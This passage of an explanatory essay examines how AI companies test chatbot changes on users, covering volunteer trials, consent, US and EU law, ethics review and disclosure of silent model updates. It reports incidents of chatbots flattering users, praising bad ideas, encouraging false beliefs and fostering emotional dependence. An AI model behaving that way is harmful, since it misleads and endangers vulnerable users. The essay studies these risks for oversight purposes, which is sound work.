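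Testing on paying customers also gives a company a stronger reason to fix the problems it finds. When Anthropic's pricing page changed, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's competing Codex, reminded people that they "vote with [their] subscription". A free user who leaves takes away no subscription revenue and may even reduce the company's computing costs. Free users matter to companies that sell advertising or hope to convert them into subscribers, but a single unhappy one has little power.

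### Whether companies test more on free users

No published figures show that AI companies test behavior changes more on free users than on paying ones. Companies rarely disclose their tests, so most known cases are ones that someone noticed. Developers who pay $200 a month are unusually likely to notice a change and write about it.

Many of the customers in the disclosed cases were paying, and the plan test involved only paying customers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some Plus and Pro users might get GPT-6.1 Terra by default in ChatGPT's Work section while others got GPT-6.1 Sol. The company did not call this a test, though giving similar customers different defaults would let it compare them.

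Even with good figures, a large number of free users in tests would not by itself show that a company had singled them out. If 95% of a chatbot's users had free accounts, a random sample of 100,000 users would include about 95,000 free users. A fair comparison would include the share of free users and the share of subscribers who were in a test on a typical day, and how risky each group's tests were.

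### Paying to go first

Companies also sell early access to new models, so their best customers are the first to receive the benefits, along with any faults the companies missed. In late May 2026, Anthropic made its new Claude Opus 4.8 the default for Max, Team Premium and some Enterprise customers, as well as API accounts, but not for Pro subscribers. OpenAI likewise gave paying customers GPT-6 a day before everyone else.

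Testing on users who pay for early access has some advantages over testing on free users. The risk falls on the people who want the new version most, and they can complain effectively if it goes wrong. Free users get the model later, after the company has had time to fix the first problems. But paying users usually think of early access as a privilege, whereas unpaid early testers tend to know that they are testing something. Unless the company says what it has not yet tested, paying for access doesn't show that users have accepted its risks.

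Anthropic was clearer about this with auto mode, which lets Claude Code act without asking permission at each step, relying instead on background safety checks. This saves time, but a mistake in those checks could let the tool do damage that its user would have stopped. Max subscribers got auto mode on April 16, 2026, and Pro subscribers got it about a month later. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* called it a research preview, and users had to turn it on.

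Anthropic later made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. By then the feature had been in use for months, and people who preferred to approve each step could still choose a different default. The announcement did not list Enterprise among the plans getting the new default.

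## Letting volunteers go first

Auto mode reached its first users only when they turned it on. A company could release every behavior change this way, limiting it to people who agree to try it until the company knows more. This would address the complaint about consent that followed Facebook's experiment. But the volunteers may differ from the people the change would hurt, and their agreement means little if nobody can tell them what the risks are.

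### OpenAI's plan for an alpha test

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in spring 2025, OpenAI said it planned "in some cases" to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users to try a model and give feedback before its launch. It did not say which cases or what it would tell the volunteers about risks.

It is unclear whether OpenAI carried out this plan. OpenAI's model release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 list many changes of tone, including a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", but no opt-in alpha. They also list "ongoing experiments" with how long models think, but don't describe anyone volunteering for them. The notes omit some launches, so they may also have omitted an alpha.

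A menu section called "alpha models" briefly appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* (2025), it contained experimental agents, which use a browser and other tools to complete tasks, and OpenAI seems to have shown it by accident. It did not offer a trial of a new personality, which was needed after the April failure.

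Companies don't always ask for users' agreement to products labeled as tests, either. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a beta feature in Codex that predicts the user's next message. It was on by default for adults on personal Pro plans, who had to find a setting to turn it off. By contrast, dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI had launched ten days earlier, did nothing for individual users until they chose to create one.

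### Businesses that test new models early

Companies more often choose early testers from their business customers. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four firms tried Claude Opus 4.6 a few days before its public release. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, asked experienced lawyers to try the model and ran it on the company's own legal benchmark, where it scored 90.2%. Staff at bolt.new, which makes software for building apps, avoided sharing their early impressions to keep from influencing one another.

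These firms are good at finding the faults they look for. They know the previous model well and have difficult tasks ready, such as a bug at bolt.new that the older model had tried and failed to fix more than five times. But they want the new model to succeed, because they can offer it to their own customers on launch day. An engineering lead at Lovable, another app-building company, compared early access to Christmas. Anthropic wrote that early testers' feedback shapes the version it releases, but gave no example of a fault it fixed after they found it.

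None of the tests Anthropic described examined flattery, emotional dependence or how the model answers someone in distress, and a few days would have been too short to observe dependence anyway. The firms also agreed only for themselves, and their customers, who got the model later, had not volunteered.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a small group of trusted organizations could use the models through the API and Codex, but not through ChatGPT. Even individual volunteers may be testing for something other than harm. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester* describes a university group that tries new features before the rest of the campus to find out whether they are usable and what help people will need. Such early access can protect later users from broken code or confusing menus, but a company that changes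 a chatbot's personality needs volunteers who use it for personal conversation.

### The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI

OpenAI has recruited volunteers at least once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when outside testers tried ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024, some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. The new mode led OpenAI to begin its first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being, with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. Voice mode was already public when the study took place, so the volunteers did not go first, but the study shows what a careful test on volunteers could look like.

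For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues recruited 2,539 adults in the United States through an online research platform, and 981 completed the study. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal (about what they felt grateful for, for example), impersonal or on any topic. This produced nine groups of about 109 people. The two voice versions differed only in their system prompts, which made the neutral voice professional and the engaging voice more expressive.

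An ethics review board approved the study, and participants gave explicit informed consent. Fang and colleagues describe this consent mainly as permission to collect and analyze their data. Participants received $100 for completing the study. The consent form and every survey included information on where to find mental health support. The researchers also monitored daily use for extreme cases and found none.

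Questionnaires measured four outcomes. The last column of the table shows the average difference in final score for people whose daily use was one standard deviation longer, adjusted for their earlier score, age, gender and assigned group.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Difference with longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
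| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

All four differences are in the harmful direction, but the largest, for emotional dependence, is only about a seventh of a standard deviation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) divided the same participants into ten groups by total usage time. The heaviest users socialized less by the end of the study and reported more dependence and problematic use.

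The study does not show that long use caused the harm, because the researchers randomized the type of chatbot but not the time people spent with it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Long conversations might also have left people less time for their friends. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign different time limits at random.

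Overall, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The comparison between voice and text is also less clear than it seems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice mode made no difference. Fang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, although these advantages faded among heavier users. But the version people were assigned also affected how much they used ChatGPT, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but fairly heavy use with text, so comparing people with equal use compares different kinds of people and loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

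Still, the researchers asked participants how they were doing, which neither Chai nor OpenAI did in their engagement tests. The trial was less suited to finding severe harm. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, and at the rate OpenAI later estimated, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but the idea stalled until reports of serious harm appeared months later.

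### How volunteers differ

Medical researchers have measured how much volunteers can differ from the people they are supposed to represent. One example is UK Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 people. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, it invited nine million people and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* found that 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of eligible people, although the participants were about three and a half years older on average.

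People who volunteer for studies tend to be healthier than the general population, which researchers call the healthy volunteer effect. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* reports that 15% of male participants aged 45 to 54 smoked, compared with 22% of men that age in the general population. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* reports that participants had 10% fewer cancers overall than the general population, and over 30% fewer lung cancers. If people in crisis were half as likely as other users to join a chatbot test, a company would need about twice as many volunteers as randomly chosen users to see the same number of crisis cases.

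The people who stay in a study can be healthier still. *Genetic influence on within-person longitudinal change in anthropometric traits* found that UK Biobank members who came back to be measured again had 20% to 50% fewer disease diagnoses than those measured only once. In the ChatGPT trial, 61% of the people who enrolled are missing from the results. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row or returned their main surveys late, and someone becoming depressed might well do either.

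With chatbots, the bias may sometimes run the other way. The people who wrote to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 about their incredible conversations with ChatGPT sound as if they would gladly have joined an alpha test. They might also have been among those most at risk, and they would probably have praised the new version if it had flattered them. A test group of enthusiasts could therefore include many vulnerable people and still give the new version excellent ratings.

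Randomly assigning volunteers to the old and new versions still gives a result that holds only for volunteers. A livelier personality might please people who enjoy trying new software but tire people who only want help with a form.

A company can partly correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. If one in ten heavy users joins a test but only one in twenty light users does, each light user in the test should count twice as much as each heavy user. In UK Biobank, weighting of this kind reduced the participants' average age from 59.5 to 56.2, close to the 55.9 of the eligible population. It also changed nearly all the relationships between characteristics that the researchers examined, and reversed the direction of some. AI companies are well placed to do this because they have usage records for people who declined as well as people who joined.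 But weighting can adjust only for what the company has recorded, and it can't make up for the absence of people in crisis if none of them volunteer.

Paid recruitment can bring in people who would never look for an alpha test. Just under half of the participants in the ChatGPT trial had used the text version at least a few times a week, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. That made them closer to ordinary users than enthusiasts would be, but less useful for studying people already attached to a chatbot.

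### Agreeing to risks that nobody can name

Phang and colleagues wrote that users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiment relating to emotional well-being, particularly one that looks for psychological harm. Four of them worked at OpenAI, which soon afterward tested a more flattering version of GPT-4o by tracking users' ratings and return visits. Read narrowly, their principle would not have covered that test, because nobody was studying well-being. That reading would let a company avoid asking for consent by not checking whether it was hurting anyone. Whether a test needs consent should depend on how the change might affect people, whatever the company chooses to measure.

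A click can be enough to sign up volunteers when the change is obvious and easy to undo. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* describes an earlier program in which users pressed a "Join alpha" banner to see ChatGPT's menus in another language. Anyone who joined could tell at once whether the translation was bad. But people may not notice how a change in personality affects their judgment, and they wouldn't learn about that effect from the same banner.

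People can consent to a risk that is partly unknown. Healthy volunteers in a drug's first human trial do this. Researchers can't list every side effect, but they can tell volunteers what the drug is supposed to do, what happened in animals, how long the trial lasts and what remains uncertain. A chatbot company could, for example, tell volunteers that the new version is warmer, that earlier warm versions sometimes encouraged false beliefs, and that nobody has yet studied the new version's effects over several months. A notice that "features may change" tells them nothing about the risk. The company also can't rely on volunteers' consent if it withholds what it knows. If its staff think a version is too flattering, as some at OpenAI did, the warning should say so.

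Agreeing to a series of changes in advance is harder. UK Biobank's participants gave broad permission for later health research on their data and samples, but not for new treatments. Joining a chatbot's standing test group is closer to agreeing in advance to new treatments. OpenAI updated the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March 2026, and someone who was happy to try shorter answers one week might object to a more intimate personality a few weeks later. Their circumstances can also change, for example if a family member dies.

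Volunteers can reasonably give standing consent to a defined kind of change, such as layout or length, for a few months at a time. The company needs to ask again for any change that could affect a volunteer's emotions or beliefs. It should ask before the volunteer uses the new version, because someone already charmed by a flattering chatbot may be in a poor position to judge whether to keep talking to it.

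### Making it safer to volunteer

A plain warning can affect the results, since people who expect flattery may look for it. The company can limit this by describing both versions to all the volunteers, then assigning each person one at random without saying which. Both groups then start with the same expectations, although some people will guess which version they have.

Volunteers should be able to leave a test as easily as they joined it. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). During a test, the company is still running the old version for everyone else, so it can easily let any volunteer switch back. It should also ask those who leave why they left, and include them in the results.

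Payment compensates people for their time, but it can make them feel less free to leave. A participant who felt worse in the third week of the ChatGPT trial had a reason to continue, because the $100 was for completing it. Paying for each day would remove most of that pressure. Larger payments would attract people who need the money, which would bring back some of the unfairness of testing on free users.

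Monitoring can protect volunteers who do not realize that something is wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant only to improve the length of replies. Automated tools work quickly but find only what they are built to detect, so a test of a model's personality also needs regular questions to volunteers about their sleep, mood and friends. It also needs a person with the authority to stop the test.

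The ChatGPT trial admitted only adults, and OpenAI has restricted dots to people aged 18 and over. That is sensible when the risk is unknown, because teenagers are less able to judge it. But people aged 13 to 17 also use ChatGPT, and if a company tests a new personality on adults and then releases it to everyone, nobody their age will have tried it before them. The company could keep teenagers on the old version while specialists in adolescent health examine how the new one responds to users their age, then offer it to a small group of teenagers who agree to try it and have their parents' permission.

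## Consent, ethics review and the law

Neither US federal law nor EU-wide law generally requires a company to get users' consent or an ethics review board's approval before running an ordinary A/B test of how a chatbot talks. Several laws do apply to certain tests, or to certain harms that a test might cause.

### How far the Common Rule reaches

The Common Rule, which protects research subjects, dates from 1991, when 14 other federal departments and agencies joined the Department of Health and Human Services in adopting it. The Social Security Administration's copy, *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, limits the rule to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Product tests that a company pays for itself normally fall outside it. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Those rules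 could cover trials of a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression, but not tests of a friendlier tone in a general assistant.

The Common Rule also excludes many company tests because it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that runs a test only to choose between two versions of its product can argue that it is not seeking such knowledge. Chai would find that harder to argue because it published its results as scientific papers, but the rule would still not cover its tests without a federal connection. The protection therefore depends on a study's funding and purpose, even though the risk to the user can be the same regardless of either.

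The federal rules leave stricter state laws in force. Maryland requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, even if the research receives no federal money. Grimmelmann argued in 2014 that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the Maryland law, but a company could again reply that a product test is not research.

Extending the Common Rule to companies would not require a consent form for every test. A review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell people about the study afterward. A comparison of two ways to lay out an answer would probably qualify for a waiver, but a test of a personality that staff suspected of encouraging delusions would not, because the risk would be more than minimal. For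 most tests, the main effect would be that someone outside the product team had to review the plan.

American companies must follow general consumer law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. People who don't know they are in a test can hardly avoid its harms, so a dangerous test might well be unfair. But this law does not specify what a company must do before a test begins.

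### The DETOUR bill

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from 2023, would have required large online services to get each user's "affirmative express consent" before dividing users into groups for certain behavioral experiments. It would have applied to services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. Accepting a general service agreement would not have counted as consent, so Facebook could not have relied on its Data Use Policy. Nobody under 17 could have given valid consent.

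A company would have had to tell the people in these experiments, at least every 90 days, what the research was for. It would also have had to tell the public about any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Users could have left an experiment after agreeing to it. If a company discovered that it lacked someone's consent and could not get it within two business days, it would have had to delete the data or, failing that, stop the research.

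The bill would have let a review board approve, change or reject each experiment. The company would have appointed the board, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023) described as internal. To limit the company's influence, the bill would have required the board to register with the FTC and disclose its members' résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would also have written rules to protect the board's independence.

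The bill covered only experiments with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". Facebook's emotional contagion experiment fits that description, but Anthropic's test of shorter plans does not. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update is harder to classify, because the company could say it was trying to make a more useful assistant and that any effect on users' feelings was incidental. Chai's companions appeal to emotions more directly, but the app had far too few users to reach the bill's threshold.

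A 2021 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives did not limit its definition of behavioral research to emotions, so it would have covered many more product tests. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* had argued that the broad language of the Senate's first version, from 2019, would let the FTC second-guess every design decision by online companies. The narrower 2023 definition partly answers this objection, but it makes coverage depend on what a company intended, when users need protection from effects nobody intended.

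The consent requirement also applied only when a company divided its users into groups. A company could have avoided it by releasing a flattering personality to everyone at once, so the bill would have written Meyer's A/B illusion into law by restricting experiments more than untested releases.

The DETOUR Act expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct.

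### Consent under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a consent rule for some AI tests that resembles the rules for medical trials. Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before putting them on the market, provided they accept several safeguards. According to Recital 141, the aim is to speed up the development of such systems.

1. The company writes a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration.
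2. It submits the plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. It registers the test in an EU database and, if it is based outside the Union, appoints a representative there.
4. It obtains informed consent from the participants before they take part.
5. It ends the test within six months, or within a year if it notifies the authority of an extension and explains why it is needed.

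Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a company must tell participants what the test is for, how long they will be in it, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. It must also give them the test's registration number, a contact and a dated copy of their consent. Participants can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Nothing published about the A/B tests at Chai, OpenAI or Anthropic suggests that users received anything like this.

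A general chatbot can fall outside these articles because of its intended use. The main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. Amendments in 2026 extended Article 60 to AI covered by certain EU product safety laws. A personality for everyday conversation is normally in neither category. A chatbot sold for grading students or screening job applicants could be high-risk, as could a voice assistant meant to recognize emotions from how people speak.

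Companies can also avoid Article 60 because it concerns tests before a system goes on the market. ChatGPT has been on the market for years, so OpenAI can treat a change to the chatbot's tone for 1% of users as an update to an existing product.

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which makes no exception for them. The requirements for high-risk systems start later, on December 2, 2027 for those in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* attributes the new dates to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026 and cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. Companies can already use the testing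 procedure, but few are likely to take on the paperwork before the requirements it helps them check become binding.

One part of the act does apply to general chatbots. Since February 2025, the act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Article 60 leaves this ban in place, so testing a forbidden system would be illegal even if users consented. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that became flattering by accident.

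Recital 141 also distinguishes consent to a test from consent to the use of personal data. Letting OpenAI learn from old conversations does not mean a ChatGPT user has agreed to try a different chatbot personality.

### TikTok Lite and assessment before launch

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks instead of asking for consent. They must do this every year and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being.

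The European Commission enforced this duty against TikTok in 2024. That spring, TikTok released a version of its app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission worried that the program was addictive, especially for children. On April 22 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching the program without first assessing the risks, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then committed to withdrawing the program from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August.

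The Commission could act this fast partly because it only had to suspect that TikTok had skipped the assessment, not show that anyone had become addicted. The duty also covers features that a company releases without any experiment, so a company can't avoid it by skipping the A/B test. In this respect the duty is better designed than the DETOUR bill, though it gives users no right to refuse. The platform also makes the first judgment about whether a change is likely to have a critical impact. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so a similar duty might not have led it to assess that update.

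How far this duty applies to ChatGPT is uncertain. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but only after the Commission designates them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. The act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. If a designation covered only search, OpenAI could argue that the duty did not extend to a warmer tone in personal conversations.

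### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have focused more on what companion chatbots do than on how companies change them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. It does not require companies to test a new personality before release or to ask users before testing one on them.

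In August 2026 a US Senate committee approved four bills to protect children online, including from addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the bills compete with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless". Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney (2026) criticized the four bills in *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote* as censoring speech and invading privacy.

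China's December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI would have required a security assessment when a company launched such a service or when new technology substantially changed it. Like the Digital Services Act, the draft made the change the reason for review, whether or not the company ran an experiment.

### Ethics review inside or beside a company

Companies can set up review boards without a law requiring them. In a 2013 essay, before the Facebook experiment became widely known, Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards", an idea he called a thought experiment. These small committees inside companies would apply the principles of research ethics to experiments on customers, asking who stood to benefit from a project and who might be hurt.

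Facebook set up something similar after the outcry over its emotional contagion experiment. In October 2014, it announced that research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, would get closer review before work began. The reviewers were senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. They would probably have recognized the emotional contagion experiment as sensitive. But they all worked for the company whose plans they were judging, and Facebook did not promise to publish their decisions or to ask users for consent.

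Some ethicists favor review boards that include both company employees and outside members, such as academics. The company could publish each decision with its reasons, so that outsiders could see if the board had approved something dubious. Smaller companies could pay an outside board, as many drug companies already do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends impact assessments for chatbots, consultation with psychologists and other experts, and checks on how chatbots behave after release. A board could use these recommendations, though they do not cover A/B tests specifically.

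The most obvious objection to ethics review of every test is the number of tests. Chai tests models at a rate of roughly 7,000 to 18,000 a year. If a board spent half an hour on each, Chai would need two to five boards meeting full time. Review also delays releases, and a company that waits a month to release a safer model leaves people with the more dangerous one.

Ethics boards for ordinary research have the same problem, and they handle it by grading studies according to risk. The Common Rule exempts some low-risk studies from most requirements, lets a single experienced reviewer approve many others, and sends the rest to the full board. If only one in a hundred of Chai's tests needed the full board, the board would review one to four a week. It could also approve one set of limits for a series of similar models, along with what the company would monitor and when it would stop a test.

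Grading works only if a product team cannot label its own risky test as routine. It helps to ask whether the company is changing the system's goal or adjusting a system that still pursues the same one. On that basis, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could have gone to the full board because it added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. A serious warning from staff, like the one OpenAI's tone team gave about that update, should also send a change to the full board.

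Some changes should not wait for a board. If a company discovers that a new version is encouraging delusions, it should be able to restore a safer one immediately and explain the decision afterward. For less urgent changes, the 30-day limit in Article 60 is one model for avoiding long delays. Internal members could also be allowed to approve a test themselves if the outside members took too long. This would prevent long waits for releases, but if companies used it often, the outside members would have little influence.

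Capture of a review board is harder to prevent, because people whose pay or future work depends on a company may hesitate to stop a profitable release. Outside reviewers can fail too. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had concerns about the Reddit experiment but could only advise. A board needs the power to stop a test and members willing to use that power. It also needs to review major changes that a company plans to release without a test. Otherwise the company could avoid review by skipping the test, just as it could avoid the DETOUR bill's consent requirement.

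### What outsiders can verify

Regulators, outside board members and users all need to know which version of a model people are getting. The Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026 by Abraham and Bucknall, measures how much companies disclose about this. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, records of changes, retirement dates and safety evaluations. The nine AI providers in the sample averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

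Eight providers kept a public record of changes, and seven published safety measurements. But the records covered new models and prices much better than changes in the behavior of existing models, and only two providers clearly marked changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version of a model its chatbot was using.

No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not link these names to the dated versions that developers used. Even a matching name would be weak evidence, because the company supplies the name and can change the system prompt or filters without changing it.

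It is technically possible to check whether at least some models have changed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so anyone who records the code can later check that the version is the same. Outsiders could also compare a chatbot's answers over time, but six of the nine providers' terms prohibited or could discourage such benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or oversight.

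One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The scores cover what companies disclose, so a company with careful private records could still score badly, though those records would not help users or regulators who could not see them.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

Current rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word for a chatbot's behavior. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific. The last column of the table shows how they apply to cases from earlier sections.

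| Trigger | What the company would have to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a large change in test results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o |
| Drift: answers to a fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the model's documentation | GPT-4o becoming more flattering |
| Component: a change to the system prompt, filters, search, tools, routing or computing budget | Record and disclose the change by a deadline | Claude Code's lower reasoning effort |

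The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has edited a system prompt. It would also have applied when OpenAI switched sensitive conversations to another model. The drift trigger could catch changes that nobody intended, but only if the test prompts reveal them. A set of mathematics questions would not have shown that GPT-4o was praising bad business ideas. The company would also need to compare each version with a fixed older one to catch gradual drift.

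Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might tune their models to the chosen prompts while behavior changed on other prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Companies would probably object to the cost and to having less freedom to make changes quickly.

Disclosure has to come before consent because people can't agree to a test, or leave one, if they don't know it exists. They also need to know how the new version differs. Without a reliable record of versions, a review board could approve one personality while users received another, and a person harmed in a test might never be able to show which version they had used.

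Publishing notice of a change still falls far short of asking permission. Most people will never read a list of updates, and those who do may have no way to keep the old version. The notice may also come late. Under the DETOUR bill, a company could have waited up to 90 days to tell people about an experiment they had agreed to. The flattering version of GPT-4o was public for about four days, and Chai's tests take about three hours. A notice three months later can explain what happened, but it comes too late for anyone who wanted to leave the test.

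## Rules for choosing who goes first

The law leaves companies largely free to decide which users get a change first, so the choice is mainly ethical. A company could try to minimize total harm, give every user an equal chance of going first, expose only people who agree, put the risk on those who gain from the change, or protect those least able to bear harm. Research ethicists and philosophers have defended versions of all these rules, but the rules often favor different groups.

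### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and the company wants to try a new personality on one million of them. The personality seriously harms 1 in 500 users in crisis and 1 in 1,000,000 other users, but the company doesn't know this. It can draw the million from all users at random, from free users only, or from volunteers. These figures are invented.

| Test group of one million | Users in crisis | Expected serious harms | Chance that nobody in the test suffers serious harm |
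|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Free users | 4,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| Volunteers | 500 | 2 | 14% |

In the random sample, about four of the 2,000 users in crisis would suffer serious harm, along with about one of the other 998,000. If the company released the personality to all 100 million users without a test, about 500 would suffer serious harm.

The volunteers would suffer least, but the company would learn least from them about people in crisis. There is a 37% chance that none of the 500 volunteers in crisis would suffer serious harm, compared with 2% for the 2,000 in the random sample.

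The calculations below assume that the company would recognize any serious harm and cancel the release. In practice, it would often struggle to tell whether the new version had caused a crisis, since people also have crises under the old one.

### Minimizing expected harm

If only harm during the test counts, the company should choose volunteers. In *Fair subject selection in clinical research*, MacKay (2016) describes a similar principle as part of the standard view in medical research. Under this principle, investigators try to minimize the total risk to participants and maximize the benefits to participants and society, so they exclude people who are more susceptible to harm. MacKay rejects this principle in favor of equal opportunity to take part.

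The random sample ranks ahead of volunteers once the company also counts harm after the test. With volunteers, there is a 14% chance that the company sees no harm and releases the personality to everyone, which would harm nearly 500 more people. That adds about 67 expected harms to the two expected in the test. With a random sample, later harm adds only about three to the five expected in the test.

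The company could also give the personality to 100,000 people at a time and stop after the first step in which anyone suffers serious harm. The expected harm during the test would then fall from 2 to 1.0 for volunteers, from 5 to 1.3 for the random sample, and from 9 to 1.5 for free users. The table adds the expected harm after release.

| Test group | Total expected harms, everyone tested at once | Total expected harms, tested in steps |
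|---|---|---|
| One million volunteers | 69 | 68 |
| Random sample of one million | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| One million free users | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| Random sample of 1.8 million | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Early stopping makes the groups almost equally safe to test on, so the most important difference is how reliably a test on each group reveals the harm. Among the three groups of a million, testing on free users then results in the least total harm, because more of them are in crisis and the test is more likely to reveal the problem. But a random sample of 1.8 million users would be just as likely to reveal it, with slightly less total harm, so the company does not need to single out free users.

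If the harm takes months to appear, short steps do not help, and the first column is the better guide.

Keeping total expected harm low can still be unfair to the people who bear it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a hypothetical gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in reduces expected deaths from 10 to 0.9. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

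### Giving everyone an equal chance

With a random draw, every user in the example has a 1% chance of getting the new personality first, and nobody at the company can steer the risk toward people who are unlikely to complain. A draw among only free users lacks this advantage because subscribers can't be selected.

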